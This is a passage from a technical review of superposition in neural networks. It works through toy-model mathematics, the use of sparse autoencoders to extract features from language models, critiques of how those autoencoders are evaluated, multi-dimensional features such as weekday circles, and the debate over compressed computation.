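The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second is the error from interference. Since $W^\top W$ has rank at most $m$, the Eckart–Young theorem on low-rank approximation implies that the total can't fall below $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the $d-m$ smallest importances. Giving each of the $m$ most important features its own dimension and dropping the others reaches this bound. This is equivalent to keeping the top $m$ principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the importance-weighted data vary most. Sparsity affects only $\sigma^2$, so it doesn't change which arrangement gives the lowest total.

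The ReLU changes the second sum. When feature $i$ alone is active, with value 1, the loss in the ReLU model is

$$I_i\left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(\langle w_i, w_j\rangle + b_j)^2.$$

When at most one feature is active, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, as in the earlier examples, and neither do small positive ones if the bias is negative enough. As $p$ shrinks, these inputs account for nearly all of the loss, so training favors arrangements that have low loss on them.

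The trained networks behaved accordingly. With 20 features in 5 dimensions, each feature 30 percent less important than the one before, the ReLU model matched the linear one on dense features (features that are always active). It kept the five most important features and used its biases to output the mean value of each of the others. As features became sparser, the less important ones began to overlap first, and the most important ones only later. A model with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way. Several outside groups, including researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, replicated these basic toy-model results.

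### Five features in two dimensions

With a bottleneck of two dimensions, one can plot the feature directions as points in a plane. Elhage and colleagues trained such a model on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the model gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the model represented the four most important features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90 percent, it represented all five as a pentagon.

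Why in this order? A simplified version of the problem, in which the features are equally important and only take the values 0 and 1, is easy to work out by hand. Dedicated directions lose three features entirely. Opposite pairs lose one, and also fail whenever both members of a pair are active. For the pentagon, we can stretch the directions to a squared length of about 1.447 and set every bias to about −0.447. When a single feature is active, its reading is then exactly 1 and its neighbours' readings are exactly 0. The expected total squared errors are:

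| Arrangement | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dedicated directions, three features dropped | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Pentagon | 1.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The pentagon makes no error on inputs with one active feature, but when two features that are not neighbours are both active, each suppresses the other and both read as 0. This affects five of the ten combinations of two features, whereas the opposite pairs have only two combinations that cancel. The pentagon is therefore best only when features are rarely active together, which in this calculation means $p$ below about 0.13. Dedicated directions are best above $p = 1/3$. The thresholds in the original experiment will be somewhat different, because its features have continuous values and unequal importance, but the same trade-off produces the sequence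 of arrangements.

### The phase diagram

Each feature thus gets its own dimension, shares one, or gets none. To find what determines the outcome, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance $I$ of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied $p$ for both from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Plotting the outcome for every combination gives a phase diagram, a map of which state occurs under which conditions.

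They compared this map with a theoretical one, built from the three natural candidates for $W$: $[1, 0]$ drops the second feature, $[0, 1]$ drops the first, and $[1, -1]$ stores both in opposite directions. We can calculate where sharing wins. A dropped feature costs its variance, which is $p/3 - p^2/4$ for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, times its importance. The opposite pair makes an error only when both features are active, and the error on each is then the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the expected loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$. Sharing therefore beats dropping the less important feature when

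$$p < \frac{4\mu}{2(1+I) + 3\mu}, \qquad \mu = \min(1, I).$$

For equally important features, the threshold is $4/7$, or about 0.57. It falls to 0.16 if one feature is ten times as important as the other. So sparse features of similar importance share the dimension. Otherwise, the more important feature uses the whole dimension.

The boundaries are sharp because each candidate's loss varies smoothly with $p$ and $I$, but the candidate with the lowest loss switches where two loss functions cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change. However, their theoretical diagram compares only the candidates they included. For three features in two dimensions, they considered dropping a feature and forming an opposite pair, but not the arrangement in which all three share the plane.

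A comment published alongside the paper shows that this kind of omission can matter. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, ignoring the biases, and found another solution in which both directions are approximately $+1/\sqrt{2}$. Both readings are then the average of the two feature values, so they do not show which feature was active. He called this the "confused feature" regime, and it occurs when the features are dense and both important. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized this could happen without correlated features.

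How much the regime matters depends on the network's lack of biases. With equal importance, the confused solution has an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Without a bias, the network outputs 0 for a dropped feature, which gives a loss of $p/3$, so confusing the two features is better than dropping one. With a bias, the network can output the dropped feature's mean, which lowers the loss to $p/3 - p^2/4$, and the two solutions tie. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes move smoothly between arrangements, which explains a blurry region in the trained models' diagram. Some settings have two separate minima, so gradient descent can get stuck in the worse one.

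### Fractions of a dimension

To describe larger models, Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. The dimensionality of feature $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2},$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. If the feature is orthogonal to all the others, the sum is just $\|w_i\|^4$ and $D_i = 1$. A dropped feature has $D_i = 0$ by convention. For directions of length 1, the common arrangements give:

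- Opposite pair: the partner's dot product is −1, so $D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2$.
- Triangle: the two others have dot products of $-1/2$, so $D_i = 1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$.
- Pentagon: the squared overlaps with the other four sum to 1.5, so $D_i = 1/2.5 = 2/5$.

In each case the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions the arrangement occupies. For example, the pentagon's five corners each have dimensionality $\tfrac25$, for a total of $5 \cdot \tfrac25 = 2$.

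Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The average share stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, rather than decreasing smoothly as features became rarer, because nearly all the represented features were in opposite pairs. The shares of individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. A share of 3/4 corresponds to a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), and 3/8 to a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions, arranged like a twisted cube). The 30-dimensional space had split into small orthogonal subspaces, each with its own simple shape, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its subspace. The ReLU fails when overlapping features are active together, and this split reduces how many are.

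The same clustering appears during training. In a model that ended with all its features in opposite pairs, the loss dropped suddenly when individual features jumped between dimensionalities. Elhage and colleagues suspect that smooth-looking loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps like these, but they tested this only in toy models.

These shapes depend heavily on the features being independent and identical. In the five-feature model with equal importances and $p = 0.05$, making one feature more frequent pushed its neighbours away and stretched the pentagon. Making it rare enough collapsed the pentagon into two opposite pairs, and the model dropped the rare feature. Two of the paper's authors later reported that the shapes also become cleaner with longer training and with more features in the same space. Elhage and colleagues write that the geometry seems "too elegant to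 be true" and is probably at least partly specific to the toy model, which seems right to me given these dependencies.

### Dividing up the width by marginal benefit

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* why some features get a whole dimension while others share. They call $D_i$ the capacity of feature $i$ and prove that the capacities add up to at most $m$. At the minimum of the loss, a small increase in capacity must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares. Otherwise, moving capacity to the feature where it helps more would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss by more than this common amount even when $D_i$ is almost 1, and gets nothing if even the first small increase from zero reduces it by less.

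Features share dimensions when each additional unit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the one before, because the network then does better by spreading capacity over several features. If each unit helps more than the one before, the best allocation gives some features full capacity and the rest none.

To calculate which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues use a network with a different task. The target is the single number $y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the network outputs $\|Wf\|^2 + b$. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error turns out to be

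$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2,$$

where $\kappa = \mathbb{E}[f_i^4]$ is the kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The first sum is the error in representing each feature's own contribution, and the second comes from products $f_i f_j$ that appear in the output but not in the target. Higher kurtosis gives more weight to the first sum, so interference matters less by comparison.

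For a given capacity, we can choose the length of $w_i$ that minimizes the loss. The benefit of a little more capacity is then

$$2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,D_i + 2}\right)^2.$$

If $\kappa > 3$, the denominator grows with $D_i$, so returns diminish and sharing dimensions can help. If $\kappa < 3$, the denominator shrinks as $D_i$ grows, and each feature gets either a full dimension or none. If $\kappa = 3$, the benefit doesn't depend on $D_i$.

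A feature that is 0 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise uniform on an interval centred at 0 has kurtosis $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, which exceeds the threshold of 3 when $p < 0.6$. Features must also have similar importance to share dimensions. At $p = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is 18, and their importances must lie within a factor of $(\kappa - 1)/2 = 8.5$ of one another.

The number 3 is specific to this quadratic model, but the budget argument needs only that extra capacity never hurts and that the network can realize every division of the budget. Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with ReLU and with GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) on the same kind of task, and again saw abrupt all-or-nothing changes for dense features and gradual sharing for sparse ones. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has a different phase diagram. With six features in three dimensions, capacity stays near 1/2 over a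 large region, as one would expect from opposite pairs, and some features share even when they are orders of magnitude more important than the others. In the quadratic model, all the sharing features instead form one large group in which any feature can overlap with any other. The kind of overlap that training produces therefore depends on the task as well as on the data.

### Correlated features

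The results so far assume independent features, which are rare in real data. Elhage and colleagues also trained models on features that are always active together but take separate values. When there was enough room, the models gave these features orthogonal directions. With less room, they placed the features side by side, so that the interference between them was positive. With even less, they merged each pair into a single direction, its principal component. For example, six features in three correlated pairs formed a hexagon in the plane when sparse and merged into their principal components as they became denser. Features that never occur together tended to lie opposite each other, where the ReLU removes the interference.

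Interference from correlated features can carry part of the signal. To find out when training exploits this, Prieto and colleagues first tested 12 features with correlations arranged in a circle, so that each feature tends to occur with its neighbours. With fewer than 6 dimensions, a ReLU autoencoder learned the same circle as a linear autoencoder, which is the arrangement given by the top principal components. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs instead. Each pair needs one dimension, so 6 dimensions are just enough for all 12 features. With 12 dimensions, each feature got its own.

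Prieto and colleagues then replaced the synthetic features with words. Each input records which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the", appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text. The network is still the ReLU toy model, so the true features are known, but their frequencies and correlations come from real language. With a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800, but strengthened again when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

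The reason is probably the size of the weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for every represented feature, so the squared weights sum to roughly $d$. Projecting onto the top $m$ principal components requires a sum of only $m$. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200, so a penalty on the weights strongly favours the projection.

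For example, in a network of width 1,000, the directions for the names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, which matches how often the months occur together in the text. No two of these directions were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so they are in linear superposition.

Both mechanisms can act on the same word. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames each had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on real text, but close to zero when the word was the only input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the validation samples that contained it. When similar words appeared without it, the negative bias and the ReLU usually kept its reconstructed value at zero. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and their experiments all use a tied readout.

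A circle can also arise without overlap among correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the relative position of pairs of US cities, such as whether one lies north-west of the other. No pair occurred more than once, so the cities were uncorrelated, but the embeddings still contained a map. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network had learned two numerical features, roughly latitude and longitude, and the map appears when we plot one against the other. It is therefore worth checking whether the features in a shape occur together in the data before attributing the shape to superposition.

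### Polysemantic neurons when width is ample

In all of these models, features share dimensions because the network has too few. According to the summary in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that the initial weights can lead to polysemantic neurons even when the network has enough capacity for every feature. Regularization, a penalty added to the loss, can then keep the features together. Shi and colleagues discuss this as incidental polysemanticity.

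Training can make two features share a neuron even when another neuron is free. For example, the ReLU toy model can have two features, two neurons and an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. This penalty is lowest when each feature uses a single neuron. If the random initial weights favour the first neuron for both features, with opposite signs, training can arrive at $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (-1, 0)$, which leaves the second neuron idle. As long as the features are not active together, the ReLU reconstructs both exactly.

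Gradient descent would have to rotate $w_2$ towards $(0, 1)$ to separate the features. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the absolute activations for feature 2 sum to $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ times its value. This factor rises from 1 to about 1.41 at 45°, then returns to 1 at 90°. For small angles, the penalty grows in proportion to $\theta$, while the overlap between the directions shrinks only in proportion to $\theta^2$. A small rotation therefore increases the loss even if the features sometimes occur together, so training leaves the weights where they are. If the signs were equal, each feature would trigger the other's readout, and the reconstruction error would push the two directions apart.

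Such accidents become rare only when the layer is very wide. If each of $d$ features were assigned to one of $m$ neurons at random, the expected number of pairs on the same neuron would be $d(d-1)/(2m)$. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons this is about 5, and about half of those pairs would have opposite signs. Avoiding all collisions would require a width well above $d^2$, although $d$ neurons suffice in principle.

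The two features in the example count as being in superposition, even though the network had no need to save space. Finding features in superposition therefore does not prove that a layer was too narrow for them.

Regularization does not always make features share neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied networks with enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity and found that too weak an L1 penalty left more polysemantic neurons, while too strong a penalty hurt performance on the task. Starting the biases at negative values, with no penalty, gave about as many single-feature neurons as the best L1 setting and a lower loss. The initial biases affect only which minimum of the loss training reaches.

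## How well does superposition explain features in real trained networks?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, whereas those of the toy models are known. The claim that a real network stores its features in superposition therefore needs separate evidence for three things: that the network has more features than dimensions, that those features are directions, and that the network uses them to compute its output. A linear probe, for example, can show that a direction in the activations predicts a property, but not whether later layers use that direction or how many other properties share the space.

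### Tokens in the language-model head

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last layer of a language model, the language-model head, is a matrix with one row per token. The model takes the dot product of each row with its final activations and converts the results into probabilities for the next token. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that there are more than fifty thousand tokens but the rows have at most a few thousand dimensions. By the counting argument, the rows must overlap unless the model ignores most tokens. They analyzed the lengths and overlaps of the rows in four families of open-weight models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and concluded that the models represent tokens in superposition.

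Liu and colleagues then used this overlap to explain a neural scaling law, the finding that a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. They started from the ReLU toy model, gave feature $i$ a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, and used weight decay to control how many features the model represented. With enough decay, the model dropped the rarer features. If it keeps the $m$ most frequent ones, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which for $\alpha > 1$ is

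$$\sum_{i > m} \frac{1}{i^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{1}{(\alpha - 1)\, m^{\alpha - 1}}.$$

How quickly the loss falls with width then depends on the data. With negative decay, which pushes every feature direction towards length 1, the model represented all the features and the loss came from interference. By our earlier lower bound, the average squared overlap is at least about $1/m$ when $d$ is much larger than $m$. Accordingly, the loss fell in proportion to $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions, up to about $\alpha = 1.5$.

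For the language models, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The fitted exponent was $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. Token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1, and at that value dropping the rare tokens would make the loss fall very slowly with width. So the fit favours overlapping tokens over dropped ones.

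But the matching exponent can't by itself establish that superposition causes the scaling law, though the explanation is plausible. Directions chosen at random have an average squared overlap of exactly $1/m$, so finding that trend in the head is weak evidence about what training did. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis treats tokens as the features and leaves the intermediate layers unmeasured. Wider models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from processing in the layers shrinks about as fast as the loss from representation. They also cite a different toy model, in which the loss is proportional to $1/m$ because many parts of the network do the same task and their errors average out. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

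### Combinations of neurons inside the model

Researchers have to choose which properties to look for inside the model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes to detect more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons. If a feature has its own neuron, a probe with $k = 1$ should detect it well. Some broad properties of the context, such as whether the text is Python code, seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in the middle layers.

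In the early layers, by contrast, many neurons responded to many unrelated word sequences, and the probes had to combine several of these neurons to detect a compound like "social security". There are far more possible word sequences than neurons, so one would expect superposition here. The sizes of the weights and biases also suggested that the first quarter of the layers use superposition much more than the rest.

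Still, the study looked for fewer features than the layers have neurons, and a feature can spread over several neurons without superposition if the feature directions are orthogonal but not aligned with individual neurons. To show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, researchers need a way to find features that they did not name in advance.

### How sparse autoencoders extract features

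The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large set. It is a form of sparse coding.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector $h$ at one layer for every token.
2. Encode each vector as $n$ numbers, $z_i = \text{ReLU}(\langle a_i, h\rangle + b_i)$, where $n$ is much larger than the width $m$. Researchers usually call these units latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may have.
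3. Decode the latents by computing $\hat h = c + \sum_i z_i u_i$. The vectors $u_i$ form the dictionary.
4. Adjust all the vectors and constants to minimize the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|u_i\|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most latents at zero. The factor $\|u_i\|$ ensures that shrinking $z_i and lengthening $u_i$ to compensate does not reduce the penalty. If the activations are sparse sums of feature directions and the method works, each $u_i$ estimates one of those directions and $z_i$ estimates the feature's value.

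In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. The share of latents that never became active in a sample of ten million tokens was about 2 percent in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. Anthropic did not publish the model's width, but language models typically have thousands of dimensions, so the live latents almost certainly far outnumber its dimensions.

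Templeton and colleagues tested whether the latents mean anything by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text that activated a latent matched that latent's description. They also changed the values of latents and found that the output of the model they were studying changed accordingly. But they acknowledged that the dictionary was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations.

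### Why a count of latents is not a count of features

The number of latents, $n$, doesn't measure how many features the model has, because the researchers choose it. All three dictionaries describe the same layer, but the largest has about eleven times as many live latents as the smallest.

For example, suppose a layer stores ten colours and ten shapes along 20 orthogonal directions of length 1, and every input has one colour and one shape. A dictionary with those 20 directions reconstructs every input exactly. "Red circle" activates two latents with the value 1, so its sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with 100 directions, one for each combination, also reconstructs every input exactly, but it represents "red circle" with a single latent of value $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The training loss is therefore lower for the 100 combinations than for the 20 features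 that the layer stores, and neither dictionary shows that the layer needs no superposition.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with the same $n$ can also learn different dictionaries of features (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). At most one of these dictionaries can be the model's own list of features.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to make the count depend less on the dictionary size by weighting latents by how much they are used. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

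$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

If $n$ latents have equal shares, $F = n$. Latents that are almost never active add little to $F$. The degree of superposition is $F/m$. In toy models, this measure had a 0.94 correlation with the true value. In the smallest Pythia model, it was highest in the early layers, which is consistent with the results from sparse probes. However, $F$ can be much smaller than the number of features when their shares are unequal. For example, two latents with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give $F \approx 1.4$, but storing both features without overlap still takes two dimensions.

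Bereska and colleagues also used the measure to test the proposal that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input designed to cause a mistake. Such a perturbation can work by activating many overlapping features whose interference adds up. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability in real networks, training against these perturbations should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that such training sometimes increased the effective number of features while making the network more robust, mainly on simple tasks with ample capacity.

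### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

After the Claude study, other groups trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and on open-weight models, and criticism of the method grew. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite studies in which latents generalized poorly to new tasks, depended on the random initialization, or did worse than other methods in applications. They then ask whether the usual evaluations could detect a bad dictionary.

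The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The autoencoders were given the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. A direction counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions.

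The problem was hard because sparse optimization needs a width of order $k \ln(d/k)$, about 101 here, which left the layer little spare width. TopK's success shows that the activations still contained enough information to find the directions. When feature frequencies varied widely, as they probably do in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A dictionary can therefore miss most of the features even when it explains most of the variance.

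The second test used real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, with 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three versions in which they restricted what training could change:

- a frozen decoder, whose dictionary directions stay at their random initial values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their initial values;
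- a frozen encoder, in which each latent responds to a random direction and training can adjust only its threshold and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came close to full training on every evaluation. In one comparison, it explained 79 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for the fully trained autoencoder. Its latents were about as easy to describe in words. Another language model used the descriptions to predict when the latents would be active, and its accuracy was 0.88, against 0.90 with full training. The soft-frozen version scored slightly higher on some tests of causal editing, in which researchers swap latent values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

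The soft-frozen directions had plenty of room to learn from the data, so they don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. A direction can turn by 37° and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, it can then have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction orthogonal to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

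The fully frozen versions, which could not do this, explained only about 60 percent of the variance and scored around 0.6 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. But the frozen decoder matched full training when researchers used the single best latent to detect a concept. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and I think that is right. Interpretable latents and good reconstruction are therefore weak evidence that a model contains the particular features in the dictionary.

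### Features with more than one dimension

So far we have assumed that each feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several. A collection of simpler features can also span several dimensions, so they needed a definition that excludes such collections. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. Points spread evenly around a circle are not reducible. Their two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since a point at the far right of the circle must have a height of zero.

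Engels et al. (2024) searched for multi-dimensional features by grouping the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examining the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles on which the days of the week and the months of the year appear in calendar order. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use these circles to calculate with days and months.

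Features in superposition can have more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are a sum of many sparse features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, and that these subspaces are nearly orthogonal. But features that can't be split into one-dimensional ones are harder to count with a sparse autoencoder. Two latents would be enough to span a circle, but both would be active for most points on it. The sparsity penalty therefore favors covering the circle with many latents that each respond to one part of it, so a single feature can be counted as dozens.

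It is still unclear whether the weekday circle is a continuous feature. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each weekday and large in between, as if the model had seven separate states. These regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the circle, like spokes.

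Gupta and colleagues tested whether the space between neighbouring days on the circle, such as Monday and Tuesday, represents the time of day, using sentences that gave a time and a day. Later times moved the activations towards the next day, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. About 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, whereas moving along a different direction, associated with late rather than early times, changed it by one to two hours.

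These results fit an alternative description in which the seven weekdays are one-dimensional features with overlapping directions in a plane. Since a sentence usually refers to one day at a time, the overlap would cause little interference. In the word experiments of Prieto and colleagues, the circle of months arose similarly from overlapping directions for words that occur together. So the weekday circle, the best-known counterexample to one-dimensional features, may be ordinary superposition.

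Numerical quantities are better candidates for continuous features. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the geometry of a task in which a model has to track how many characters a line of text already contains to decide where to break it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes the character count as a helix, which no single direction can describe because it circles in a plane while advancing along a third axis.

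But the evidence that the model relies on the helix is mixed. Removing the three dimensions of the helix had little effect on line breaking at the usual line widths, although it increased the error at larger ones. A fixed helix also fitted the model's activations poorly over the full range of 20 to 300 characters, with an $R^2$ of 0.18.

### Reading a feature and using it

The best evidence that a network uses a feature comes from changing the feature and observing the output. Probes can't replace such experiments, because even random networks contain many readable features. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a layer with suitable random weights, given a list of binary features, lets a linear readout approximately recover the AND of every pair (whether both features are active). The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. A successful probe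 for "French and about sport" would therefore not show that the network had learned this combination or uses it.

Even with a correct list of features, the connections between them would be hard to interpret. If two layers store their features in superposition, the effective weight between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next depends partly on how much their directions overlap with those of other features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted part of these weights interference weights. They trained pairs of toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random seeds. The weights needed for the task were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

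Earlier experiments on a one-layer language model showed a similar pattern, which suggests that real models have interference weights too. This is indirect evidence for superposition that doesn't depend on counting latents, but the researchers describe their note as very preliminary. Interference weights also mean that a nonzero weight between two features may serve no purpose, so researchers can't simply read a network's computation from its weights.

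### Why storing features is cheaper than computing them

The widths we calculated earlier are for storing features and reading them back. A network must also compute new features from the stored ones, which requires greater width. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute $d'$ Boolean outputs at once. In one family of tasks, each output is the AND of two inputs, and in another, the outputs are the inputs in a different order. At most a fixed number of inputs are active at a time, and the inputs, neurons and outputs may all be in superposition.

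With this much sparsity, storing the outputs takes a width of order only $\log d'$. Computing them takes at least of order

$$\sqrt{d' \log d'}$$

neurons. For networks that never make errors, the proof is a counting argument:

1. There are $d'!$ ways to reorder $d'$ features, and the same network must be able to carry out any of them once we set its weights accordingly.
2. The weights must therefore contain enough information to identify one reordering, which takes $\log_2(d'!)$ bits, or roughly $d' \log_2 d'$.
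3. A network with $m$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has of order $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $m^2$ must be at least of order $d' \log d'$.

Storing features avoids this requirement because the same random directions work whatever the features mean. But to compute ANDs, the weights must specify which two inputs to combine for each output. Adler and Shavit prove a similar bound for networks that make some errors, and construct networks that come within roughly a logarithmic factor of it.

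The gap between the neurons needed to store features and to reorder them grows with the number of features. If the weights form a single square matrix with 8 bits per weight, reordering a million features takes at least about 1,500 neurons, which is close to our earlier estimate for storing a million features with ten active. For a billion features, the storage estimate rises only to about 2,100 neurons, while reordering takes at least about 60,000.

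For these tasks, a network with $m$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ features, even though it could store exponentially many. The number of weights is therefore a better guide than the width to how many features a network can compute. But the bound applies only to architectures that can do every task in the family. A single task with a regular structure, such as copying all the features unchanged, may need far fewer neurons.

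### The dispute over compressed computation

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have an example of training finding them. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. An obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, its average squared error is $1/6$, so the average over all the inputs is $1/12$, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss than this, which suggested that it computed more than 50 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

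Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network first embedded the 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection also carried these embedded inputs past the neurons and added them to the output. The random directions overlap slightly, so each input leaked into the outputs of the others, and the neurons could reduce the loss by correcting the leak. The task is mathematically equivalent to training the neurons alone on the target

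$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where $M$ is the identity matrix minus the Gram matrix of the embedding directions.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the term. The advantage grew with the size of $M$ up to a point, and the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions that matter most in $M$. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reconstruct the network's method, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. Still, the advantage disappeared at $M = 0$, which is strong evidence that the mixing term caused it.

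Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, their network learned only half of the 100 ReLUs. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well.

This is because higher powers penalize large errors more. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half of its outputs and 0 on the others, while a second has an error of 0.75 on all of them. The average squared errors are 0.5 and about 0.56, so squared error favours the first network. The average fourth powers are 0.5 and about 0.32, which favours the second. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, produced the even solution.

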